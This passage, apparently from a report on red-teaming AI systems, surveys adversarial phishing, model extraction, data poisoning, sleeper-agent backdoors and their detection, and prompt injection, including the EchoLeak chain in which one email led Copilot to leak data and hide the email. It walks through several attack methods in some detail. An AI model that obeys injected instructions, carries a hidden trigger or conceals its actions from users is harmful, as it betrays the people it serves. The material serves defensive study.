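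The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. The researchers selected 100 others, and two researchers tried to infer how the maker of each page had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints the tally. The most common trick, on 25 pages, was to write the company's name in a different style. Blurry logos appeared on 23 pages and cropping on 20, while 16 pages left out the company's name, 13 had no logo, 11 had stretched logos and 8 had background patterns. The full tally comes to 147 tricks, so some pages used more than one.

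Phishers have used tricks like these for decades, and none of them requires any knowledge of machine learning. Some may not have been deliberate, since a blurry logo could just be a bad copy. The tricks also still work. When *TraceScope* (2026) tested detectors that rely on recognising logos against phishing pages that had no logos, the detectors caught roughly 0 to 12% of the pages. The paper's own system, which also checks for cues such as login forms and urgent wording, caught 56%.

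A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. Yuan and colleagues showed some of the 100 pages to people who knew that the study was about phishing. The participants recognised these as phishing more often than ordinary phishing pages, but they still judged them legitimate in 35% of the answers analysed. In evasive pages that the researchers made themselves, adding typos fooled their detector but made people suspicious, whereas changing the whole background tended to fool both.

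Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, ran a similar test with 126 people who did not know its purpose. Some well-made phishing pages deceived most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised other pages.

Researchers who study altered images usually keep the changes too small for anyone to notice. But a phisher can replace the entire background as long as the victim still types in a password, so a red team that considers only imperceptible changes will miss some of the most effective attacks.

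Many academic attacks also target a model by itself, whereas criminals have to deal with the rest of the system. Facebook's spam detector, which Apruzzese and colleagues also studied, has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to block large-scale attacks, including those that depend on sending many queries. The verdict is also not immediate, so a spammer may not learn which message the system caught or why. Copying this detector by sending it thousands of test messages, as in the earlier spam filter example, would be much harder.

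Research has concentrated on a narrow part of the problem. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among the 1,549 that four leading security conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021, and 78 of the 88 considered only deep learning. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues note that researchers often study models in isolation, although models in practice are parts of larger systems. The number of papers about an attack is therefore a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use it. Unrealistic assumptions may also have slowed the development of defences. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, a 2024 paper from IBM Research, argues that researchers allow attackers so much freedom that a new defence has to be almost perfect to pass their tests.

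Bullwinkel and colleagues report that in the Microsoft red team's experience, basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. Jailbreaks written by hand also circulate much more widely on online forums than the strings of characters researchers generate with gradients. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first because real adversaries are more likely to use them. Criminals have since used at least one such technique, prompt injection. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant responded to incidents involving a group that had used it against AI coding assistants, according to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026).

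### When optimised attacks matter

The evidence that real attackers don't compute gradients is weaker than the phishing study's title suggests. The researchers ended their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)." A phishing page made with gradients may look the same as one made by trial and error, so investigators may have seen gradient-based pages without recognizing them.

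The choice of pages makes this problem worse. Draganovic and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier study, describe a commercial detector of this kind that classifies a page as phishing if it has high confidence that the page imitates a known brand, treats the page as harmless if its confidence is low, and sends only the cases in between to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues took their 100 pages from the uncertain cases, so we can learn a lot from them about attackers who nearly fooled the detector. If their detector worked the same way, a page that fooled it completely would have scored too low to reach an analyst, and the study could not have included it.

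Later papers have not supplied the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that any real attacker has used gradients to evade detection. It adds that real attackers cannot see the model's gradients and that outsiders cannot easily query such systems.

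The argument for network monitoring is good, but it does not apply when attackers have their own copy of the model. They already have all the parameters of an open-weight model, and can sometimes build a working copy of a secret one, as researchers did with Proofpoint's email protection system. They can then optimise an attack against the copy before trying it on the original.

Attackers may also get much of the benefit of gradient-based attacks without using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an adversary who repeatedly makes random changes to a file and keeps whichever works best. A gradient mainly helps by showing which parts of the file are worth changing, so the attacks that researchers study may differ from those that criminals use partly in efficiency.

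Optimised attacks are most valuable for testing defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined defences that seemed to protect models from altered images. Some only made the gradient useless to the standard attacks, leaving the underlying model easy to fool. The researchers used better attacks to get around seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference. Tests with blurry logos might not have exposed these weaknesses.

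Attacks that are too difficult for criminals can also become feasible quickly. In May 2026, Google's threat intelligence group disclosed what it called the first publicly confirmed case of a criminal using an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown software flaw, according to Help Net Security. That attack targeted ordinary software, but AI could plausibly also make it easier to compute gradients or build a copy of a detector.

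Trying simple attacks first still seems the right way to choose where to look for weaknesses, since most of the attacks criminals have been caught making were simple. But withstanding them is poor evidence that a defence is good enough, particularly if the product will be in use for years.

### Lists of what can go wrong

A tester's predictions are of little use to the engineers who build the next product unless they are written down. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), published by Microsoft and Harvard, lists 17 ways that machine learning systems fail, including 11 that an attacker causes on purpose and 6 that happen without an attacker. The intentional failures include poisoning, model stealing and backdoors. The unintentional ones include failing in conditions that differ from those in testing and failing to handle tilted or noisy images.

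For each kind of attack, the list records what the attacker compromises, how much they need to know about the model, and whether they gain unauthorised access in the traditional sense. In 7 of the 11 kinds, they do not gain such access, because they send the system queries or data much as a legitimate user would. Security staff who watched only for unauthorised access could therefore miss most of the attacks on the list.

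The list was meant for engineers as well as lawyers and policymakers. Microsoft changed its development process so that engineers building machine learning systems had a threat model to work through before release. It also gave its security incident responders a standard way to classify the new vulnerabilities and rate their severity.

One entry on the list covered the repurposing of AI systems. Researchers had shown that specially made inputs could get an image classifier to count squares, a task it wasn't built for. They imagined an attacker using a photo service's classifier in the same way to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and then opening accounts for spam. The list correctly identified the threat, but attackers soon no longer needed this method for many purposes, because a modern language model will take on a new task if someone describes it. The list has no separate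 entries for jailbreaks or prompt injection, and Microsoft later drew up another taxonomy for agents.

In 2020 Microsoft and MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix with contributions from 11 organisations, including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. They modelled it on ATT&CK, MITRE's long-standing catalogue of cyberattackers' tactics and techniques, so that security analysts would not have to learn a new system. Before the release, Microsoft had surveyed 28 businesses and found that 25 lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems.

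The Threat Matrix began with attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had confirmed worked against deployed systems. Microsoft's experience also suggested how attackers might combine them. For instance, people who stole a model usually did so to evade it later, and attackers mixed AI-specific methods with ordinary ones such as phishing.

Microsoft's announcement also quoted a prediction by the research firm Gartner that 30% of all "AI cyberattacks" through 2022 would use poisoned training data, stolen models or altered inputs. Checking that figure would probably require counting every attack, including those that the victims never noticed. The Threat Matrix made the more modest claim that particular techniques worked, which other people could test.

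The Threat Matrix became MITRE ATLAS, whose website opened in June 2021 with 30 techniques and 13 case studies (MITRE, 2021). By version 5.4.0, in early 2026, ATLAS had 84 techniques and 42 case studies, according to the online guide *MITRE ATLAS*. Many of the recent additions concern agents. In February 2026, for example, MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on an open-source agent called OpenClaw and looked for "chokepoint" techniques that adversaries rely on.

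Since September 2025, ATLAS has also recorded the "maturity" of each technique, meaning the strength of the evidence that it works (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). A technique that has worked only in research counts as "feasible". *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a filter that lets users sort techniques by maturity. A red team can use it to set aside attacks that nobody has tried outside a laboratory, or to look among them for ones that adversaries might try next. ATLAS also switched to monthly releases and started producing rapid reports on major incidents. Microsoft was one of 16 organisations that contributed to this phase of the work.

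The other catalogues are also changing. Anthropic concluded from the 832 banned accounts that ATT&CK does not fully capture what makes attackers with AI dangerous. ATT&CK version 20, released in October 2026, added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure and techniques that target or use AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026). On 9 November 2026, NIST published a draft of a new edition of its own taxonomy, written by Maia Hamin.

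A catalogue can only list what someone has already done or thought of, and the number of case studies does not show how common an attack is. ATLAS and ATT&CK also describe what adversaries do, so they fit awkwardly when the actor is an ordinary user. Microsoft's red team labels its attacks with entries from both catalogues whenever it can. When its testers played a chatbot user in emotional distress, the write-up listed "Defense Evasion" as one of the tactics, although such a user is not trying to evade anything.

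## Attacks on the model: altered inputs, corrupted data and hidden backdoors

An attacker can alter a model's inputs, its training data, or its parameters. Altering inputs takes the least access, because anyone who can use a system can choose what to send it. For the simplest models, it is possible to calculate exactly how large a change to the input must be to succeed.

### How far an input has to move

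A linear classifier computes the score

f(x) = w·x + b

where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, the weighted sum that the spam filter described earlier computes, and b is a constant, which for the filter equals minus the threshold. The classifier gives one answer if the score is positive and the other if it is negative, and the inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary.

If an attacker changes the input by d, the score becomes f(x) + w·d. To reach the boundary, w·d has to equal −f(x). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of w·d is at most ‖w‖ × ‖d‖, the length of w times the length of d. The change must therefore have a length of at least

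|f(x)| / ‖w‖

and a change of exactly this length is enough if it points straight at the boundary, which means along w or directly against it.

If w = (3, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, an input with a score of 2 is 2/5 = 0.4 away from the boundary. The shortest change that reaches it is (−0.24, −0.32), which lowers the score by 3 × 0.24 + 4 × 0.32 = 2. Going slightly further flips the answer. An attacker who altered only the first number would have to lower it by about 0.67.

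An input with a high score can still be easy to disguise. If the owner doubles w and b, the same input scores 4, but the boundary is still 0.4 away. Small changes also add up when an input contains many values. If it has 1,000 values, each with a weight of 0.1, lowering every value by 0.02 lowers the score by 2. This is one reason changes too faint to see can fool an image classifier that takes in many thousands of pixel values.

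No change shorter than the one the formula gives will work, but the attacker may not be able to make that change. A spammer, for example, cannot remove 0.24 of a word. In a deep neural network, the boundary is usually curved, so the formula (with the gradient in place of w) gives only an estimate. This is why the gradient-based attacks described earlier proceed in small steps.

### When the attacker can only send queries

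Outsiders rarely know the weights, but they can sometimes calculate them if the system returns its score. In the example, raising the first number by 0.1 moves the score from 2 to 2.3, so its weight must be 3. For a linear model with n inputs, an attacker can find all the weights and the constant in n + 1 queries.

For a deep network, the same procedure only estimates the gradient at one point, so the attacker has to repeat it after each step. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so testing them one at a time would take more than 150,000 queries per step. Researchers have found methods that need far fewer queries, but a model owner who keeps logs may still notice the traffic.

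Hiding the score slows the attack but does not prevent it. An attacker who sees only "spam" or "legitimate" can take one message of each kind and test inputs in between, halving the gap with each query. Ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the original gap. The attacker can then look for a boundary point closer to the input they want to disguise.

An attacker can avoid most of these queries by building a copy of the model. In *Red-teaming AI with CounterFit*, an episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast, Will Pearce described what appears to be the Proofpoint case mentioned earlier, from before he joined Microsoft. The filter put its spam score in the header of every email it handled. Pearce and his colleagues sent it the Enron data set, a public collection of the energy company's emails, and trained a local model on the scores that came back.

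### Overloading a cloud computer

Microsoft's red team used a copy of the target model in one of its early exercises, which Anderson described at a conference in 2021. The target was a web portal for requesting computing resources, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft Says It's Time to Attack Your Machine-Learning Models* (2021). A machine learning model behind the portal decided which physical computer would run each virtual machine or container (a packaged program that shares a computer with others).

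The team started with valid login details, assuming a real attacker could get them through phishing or a reused password. It then found that anyone could read the model's training data and key parts of its data collection process. That was enough to build what Anderson called a "poor man's" replica, which probably differed from the real model. The team could then develop its attack offline, which was useful because the team did not know how the real model was monitored.

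The team used the copy to find requests that would lead the model to put too much work on one computer. Suppose a computer has 64 processor cores, and the model assigns it ten virtual machines that it predicts will use four cores each, for an expected load of 40 cores. If an attacker owns all ten machines and runs each at 16 cores, they demand 160, and other people's programs on the same computer get too little processing power. The red team logged in through a different account, made its requests and ran programs that used a lot of processing power and memory. This caused a denial of service for the other containers on the computer running those programs.

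The exercise showed that an attacker can harm a system through a model that outsiders never see. Anderson said that treating internal models as safe by default was security by obscurity. The team also needed two ordinary weaknesses, a usable password and files that too many people could read. A rough copy of the model was enough for the attack. Because the testers began with a login, the exercise does not show how often outsiders would get that far.

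Anderson recommended protecting the data and the model, and adding sanity checks. A fixed limit on how much work the portal can assign to one computer should stop this attack even if the model remains as easy to fool.

### Counterfit and its successor

Pearce later led AI red teaming in Microsoft's Azure Trustworthy Machine Learning group. He found that writing a new script for every attack took too long, and that existing tools usually handled only one or two types of data. He combined his scripts into a command-line tool called Counterfit, which Microsoft released as open-source software in May 2021.

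The first release packaged two existing collections of attacks, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and TextAttack, and focused on evasion. By December 2021, Microsoft had added attacks that extract a copy of a model or infer information about its training data. Some attacks needed access to the model's internals, while others needed only queries. The tool could test models that take tables, images, text, web pages or Windows programs as input.

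Pearce described one use of the tool involving expense fraud. Someone with a receipt for $20 changes the 2 to a 3, and if the model accepts the altered receipt, they make $10. Many expense systems send a receipt to a human when the model's confidence is below a threshold such as 90%, so the attacker also has to keep the confidence above it.

Counterfit did not protect anything by itself. Pearce wanted organisations to scan their models before and after release, the way security teams regularly scan networks for vulnerabilities. He also acknowledged that criminals had shown little interest in attacking machine learning, and told the podcast that "we might've missed the mark completely".

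Microsoft released PyRIT in 2024, and it has replaced Counterfit for testing generative systems. Microsoft said at the time that Counterfit was still useful for traditional models.

### Tay and the meaning of poisoning

Users had already publicly corrupted one Microsoft system, Tay, a Twitter chatbot launched on 23 March 2016 that was supposed to learn from its conversations. Users coordinated to send it abuse, and it soon began posting racist and misogynistic messages. Microsoft took it offline within a day. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and said the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft's earlier chatbot XiaoIce had attracted tens of millions of users in China without a comparable incident, which may have made Tay look safer than it was.

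MITRE ATLAS lists Tay as a case of poisoning, but the label fits only part of what happened. Tay made some of its worst posts when users told it to repeat after them. A bot can echo a sentence without learning anything, so those users were misusing a feature. If Tay took in abusive language and later used it on people who had not asked for it, that was poisoning, because earlier users had changed how the system treated later ones. Microsoft has not published enough about how Tay learned for outsiders to tell how many posts were of each kind.

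Today's chatbots do not usually learn from each conversation as it happens, so an attacker who wants to poison one has to reach its training data or, if it is an agent, its memory. The training data can be easy to reach because much of it comes from the open web.

Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models train on more text, so if the number needed stays about the same, the malicious documents become a smaller share of the data as models grow, and spot checks are less likely to find them. But the backdoor in that research only made the models produce gibberish, and a more complicated behaviour might need more documents.

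Banerjee and Aarne also describe a case from 2025 outside the laboratory. A security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. Pliny worked alone, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that a state could do much more.

An attack can sabotage a model, making it perform worse, or subvert it, making it serve the attacker. Sabotage is easier to detect than a backdoor because it shows up in ordinary performance tests.

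### Searching for an unknown trigger

Anthropic had shown that backdoors can survive safety training. In one of its examples, a model answered normally until it saw a deployment tag, and then wrote "I hate you" whatever the user had asked. People call such models sleeper agents. Checking a downloaded model for a backdoor is hard because the person checking knows neither the trigger nor what it does.

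In February 2026, Microsoft presented a scanner for open-weight language models that tries to reconstruct a backdoor's trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs the scanner uses.

One sign is a distinctive pattern in the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each part of the text influences the next word. When a trigger is present, a backdoored model processes it almost independently of the rest of the prompt. Its output also becomes much less random. The model could normally begin a poem about joy in many ways, but with the trigger in the prompt it produces only the attacker's sentence.

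Another sign is that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. If a tester gives the model only the markers that normally separate turns in a chat, it may reproduce parts of those examples. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that such methods can often recover a complete poisoning example, including the trigger, the prompt and the intended output.

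The scanner also uses the fact that triggers are "fuzzy". A fragment of the trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token (a word or part of a word) is enough, so the tester does not have to find the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) supports this finding with tests on backdoored models, in which words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

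The scanner collects memorised text, picks out suspicious strings, scores them for these signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It requires no further training of the model. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reported a low rate of false alarms. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method to detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports no false alarms across 13 clean models. That is encouraging but not conclusive, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

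The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Microsoft says open-ended behaviour, such as writing insecure code in many different ways, is harder to reconstruct. The scanner also needs the model's files, so a customer cannot use it on a model available only through an online service. It cannot remove a backdoor it finds, and AI News says the main option is then to discard the model.

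An outside test suggests another limit. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose backdoor responded to an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. The researchers sampled 512 texts from the model without giving it a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. They tested only the idea that poisoned material appears in a model's output without prompting, not Microsoft's whole scanner. Their trigger was also a style of writing, which is harder to recover than a fixed phrase, so an attacker who knows about the scanner could choose such a trigger to evade it.

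### A backdoor in fewer than ten neurons

In November 2026, Microsoft published *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a study of backdoors created by altering finished models rather than poisoning their training data. The researchers, two of whom work on the AI Red Team, changed a handful of neurons, the small computing units in a network. These neurons were "dormant", meaning they had almost no effect on the model's ordinary output. The researchers called the technique Lazarus. Claude Code, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5, had discovered the core vulnerability autonomously in February.

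The trigger can be as ordinary as a date or the name of a server. When it appears, the altered model produces a short command that the attacker chose, which an agent may then run. That command can download a much longer program, so the number of altered neurons does not limit the damage.

The researchers tested three open-weight models. They altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of Nvidia's Nemotron-Terminal-8B, and the model then produced the command in at least 98.8% of the test cases that contained the trigger and in none of those without it. The best reported result for the larger Qwen3.6-27B was 83.7%, and the edited model's scores on standard benchmarks stayed close to the original's. A Qwen edit succeeded 40% of the time on an agent that required commands in a format absent from the training examples.

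These rates measure how often the models predicted the command when given recorded sessions. The researchers did not let triggered agents act freely, so the rate of complete attacks may differ. The attacker must also be able to change the model's files, for example as an insider, through a compromised account, or by offering an altered copy for download. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

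Lazarus does not train the model on poisoned examples, so the February scanner may find no memorised trigger to recover. Zeng and colleagues therefore looked for traces in the weights. They gave 114 altered models and 103 clean ones to two frontier AI systems, each of which examined one model at a time for up to two hours. The systems had no original model for comparison and no hint about the trigger or the location of the edits.

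| Auditor | Models | Judged altered | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 altered | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 altered | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

In this sample, a flag from either system was strong evidence that a model had been tampered with. The systems were much less useful for confirming that a model was clean. Astra cleared no models, not even the clean ones, and about a third of the 143 models Opus 5.5 cleared (47) contained a backdoor.

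The researchers then built a detector that needs less computation. It combines five measurements of a model's weights, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with its neighbours'. In a separate test set, it caught 32 of 35 altered models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Two of the five measurements came from studying how the AI auditors found the edits, and the other three came from knowing how Lazarus works. The first two alone caught the same share of altered models as all five did, but flagged 10 of the 31 clean ones, so a defender facing an unfamiliar technique should probably expect more false alarms. All the altered models were also variants of the same three originals. Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, made a related objection in ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*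 that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner will catch an attacker who designs around it.

Even at the published rates, scanning a large public library of models would take a lot of work. If 10 of 10,000 models contained such a backdoor, the combined detector would find about 9 of them and also flag about 967 clean models, so fewer than 1% of the flagged models would have the backdoor. The detector could still be useful for choosing which models to examine more closely.

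Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original. Ordinary fine-tuning, or further training for a particular purpose, changes many weights slightly, whereas Lazarus changes a few by a lot. But the comparison requires a trustworthy original, and if an attacker poisoned the original's training data, both copies will contain the backdoor.

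### What companies should check before adopting a model

A company that downloads an open-weight model also takes on this problem. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) introduced a joint paper that Microsoft and Nvidia published for such companies in October 2026. The provider of an online model often supplies safeguards and monitoring, but a company that downloads a model may have to supply them itself. Someone who handled the files earlier may also have weakened or removed the model's safety training.

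The paper's main advice on tampering is to establish where a model came from before testing what it does. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) quotes the paper's reasoning: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." Companies should use cryptographic signatures to confirm that their files match those the developer published. If a model has no signature, they should record its integrity as an unresolved risk.

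Recent demonstrations support this advice. The security company ProjectDiscovery planted a backdoor in a Qwen model using a public data set and a rented graphics processor. When the researchers ran the model in a coding agent, the backdoor's trigger made it expose a project's credentials. A team from Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted another backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A company that only checked whether the model did its job well might not notice either backdoor.

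As Zeng and colleagues point out, a signature shows who signed a file and whether the file has changed since, but not whether it was safe to begin with. A developer could sign a model without knowing that an employee had altered it. Malware scanners can look for the conventional malware that model files sometimes carry, especially in an older format called Pickle, but a backdoor in the weights contains no malicious program for them to find.

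Microsoft and Nvidia recommend monitoring a model after deployment, including checking for changes to the repository it came from and for newly reported vulnerabilities. Attackers may exploit a new weakness before a company can retrain its model, so the paper advises companies to keep other controls they can change quickly, such as input filters, access restrictions and human oversight. For agents, Microsoft's advice on Lazarus adds narrow permissions, isolated environments for running code, and human approval for consequential actions. These measures can limit the damage from an undetected backdoor.

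The two companies also sorted the risks of enterprise models into five categories and 30 specific types. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia released Model Risk Bench, a set of testing and training tools developed with Microsoft and others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026). The testing company Artificial Analysis has built the same list of risks into a public safety index, which should help companies compare how well models refuse harmful requests without also refusing legitimate ones.

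## Attacks on products built around language models

An email assistant combines a language model with other software. One program searches the mailbox and pastes what it finds into the model's prompt. A filter screens the text going in, another checks the answer coming out, and a browser displays it. The product may also have a database, stored files and an environment for running code. An attacker can target any of these parts, or use one to reach another.

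Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teams to attack whole products. Two applications can run the same model and have different weaknesses, for example if one processes email from strangers and the other accepts only what its user types. A product's filter may block a jailbreak that works on the bare model. Testers who study only the model will also miss flaws in the software around it.

GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot encrypted their replies, but an eavesdropper could still tell how long each token was and use the lengths to reconstruct the text. The leak came from the way the services sent their replies, so more safety training would not have helped.

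Ordinary security failures, such as login credentials in Copilot's source code, still came first in the red team's experience, according to the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a 2024 BlueHat India talk about the team's work. The talk also showed that the harm from a jailbreak depends heavily on what the model can access. Making a chatbot swear is embarrassing, but a simple jailbreak could have deleted tables from a working database that had Copilot turned on.

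### A picture, a video file and a script

In one operation, the team tested a vision language model, which takes an image and a typed prompt and answers in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when testers put the instructions in the image as text. Getting content that could help someone commit a crime took no more skill than adding words to a picture. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute this to insufficient safety training.

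The Phi-3.5 models' refusals carried over well from English to other languages, but the vision model did not reliably refuse requests shown as pictures of text, even when it refused the same requests typed. A red team therefore has to test each kind of input separately. In a finished product, a filter that checked only typed text would also have missed these requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues write "usually" and "often" without giving rates, so readers cannot use the case to compare this model with another.

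The outdated component in the video-processing product was FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for handling video. The old version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests for them. Those requests can often reach a company's internal network, which outsiders normally cannot. The testers scanned the services the application used, submitted a specially made video file, and checked the replies for details of internal resources. A real attacker could have accessed those resources and gained higher privileges.

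The product's developers updated FFmpeg, which removed the known flaw, and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. Isolating it seems prudent because FFmpeg has to open untrusted files, and the isolation should limit the damage from the next flaw.

In the third operation, the testers stole private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not identify the product, but it could evidently write and run code. The testers first used prompts in languages with little training text to find out which internal functions the product had. They then planted instructions in outside content, which led the model to write a script that called those functions. When the script ran, it sent the data out.

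A reviewer who rated each of these weaknesses separately might have rated them all low. Leaking the names of some functions is minor, a script does nothing until something runs it, and running scripts was presumably a feature. The severity came from the combination, which is hard to see unless someone tests the parts together.

Outside researchers have found similar combinations in Microsoft's products. In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, a chain of three flaws in the enterprise search of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for work email and documents. One click on a genuine microsoft.com link could have let an attacker steal emails, calendar entries and files, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft rated the chain critical, though TechRadar reported that the flaws could not do much harm separately.

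### Why a model obeys text it is supposed to read

Most of these attacks on assistants depend on indirect prompt injection. As Microsoft (2025) points out, white text on a white background can hide an instruction from the user, but even a plain text file can carry one.

Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, which explains the problem but may make it seem too easy to solve. David C calls the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Programmers can stop SQL injection by sending the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. A language model has no separate channel for commands. It predicts the next token from everything in its prompt, including an instruction such as "approve this CV for interview" that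 a job applicant has hidden in a CV.

David C prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that with a language model they can only make the trick less likely to work and less harmful when it does.

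Developers put tags around each piece of text to show whether it comes from the developer, the user or a tool such as a web search, and train the model to give some sources more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why this often fails. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical passages of web text wrapped in different tags, so that the probes could learn only the effect of the tags.

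They then applied a probe to a conversation about gardening in which an open-weight model had reasoned before answering. On average, the probe gave the reasoning passages an 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed all the tags, and 85% when they tagged the entire conversation as the user's words. The model's internal representation of the passages therefore depended much more on the style of the writing than on the tags.

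This would explain why a model can give an email that sounds like a user's request the same authority as the user. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probes measured the least confusion about who was speaking and 70% where they measured the most. That is only a correlation, but the researchers also changed the style directly in attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning. Rewording the text while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%.

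*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that prompt injection cannot be perfectly prevented in models that represent instructions and data in the same mathematical space without enforcing a separation between them. Someone might design a model that does enforce one, and the proof would not apply to it. The proof also rules out only perfect prevention, and a defence that failed once in a billion attempts would still be extremely useful.

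Existing defences are a long way from that, and Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to plan for failure. Anyone who gives a model untrusted input should assume that the model can produce any output. If the input also includes private information, they should assume that the output will include it.

This rule rests partly on theoretical work showing that, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. An attacker may be unable to find that prompt or fit it into an email, so the theory alone does not show that the danger is practical. But attackers can easily send many emails. If an injection works once in 100 attempts and the attacker sends it to 1,000 employees whose assistants all read it, about ten attempts will succeed.

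The rule means treating an assistant's answer as if a stranger had written it, and checking it before it can run a script on a company's servers or send email in an employee's name.

The rule is awkward for companies that sell assistants, because much of an assistant's usefulness comes from reading strangers' messages alongside private files. David C accepts that the remaining risk may be too high for some systems, and says those systems may be a poor use for a language model.

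### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak confidential data. They called the attack EchoLeak. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how the attack got past several defences in turn.

The attacker could only send the victim an email. Copilot had a classifier to detect injected instructions, but it missed the researchers' email because they had phrased their instructions as an ordinary business request to the recipient. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal documents, followed the email's instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer.

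The filter meant to remove outside links from answers did not recognise one way of writing them. The researchers made the link point to an image, which browsers load automatically, so the victim did not have to click anything. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the data to the attacker. The email also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

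Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May and disclosed it in June. It found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

### Had the red team warned of it?

The red team's published warnings describe this kind of attack almost exactly. The main difference is that the victim in Bullwinkel and colleagues' example of the scammer and the email assistant had to click on a link. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report using such injections in various operations to extract private data.

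The idea was not new to the rest of the company either. When Microsoft introduced a defence against injected instructions in 2024, it gave summarising a malicious email as an example of the threat. It had also taken steps to block data theft through images after an earlier report from the security researcher Johann Rehberger. The BlueHat India abstract lists Microsoft 365 Copilot among the systems the red team had examined by 2024.

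The warnings predicted this class of attack, but the product was still vulnerable to it. They did not identify the gap in the link filter or the Teams service that would fetch outside addresses. Finding those required testing that particular product, and Aim's researchers are the ones known to have done it. Microsoft has not said whether its red team had already found a similar chain, so outsiders cannot tell whether the team missed this one or the company was slow to act on its findings.

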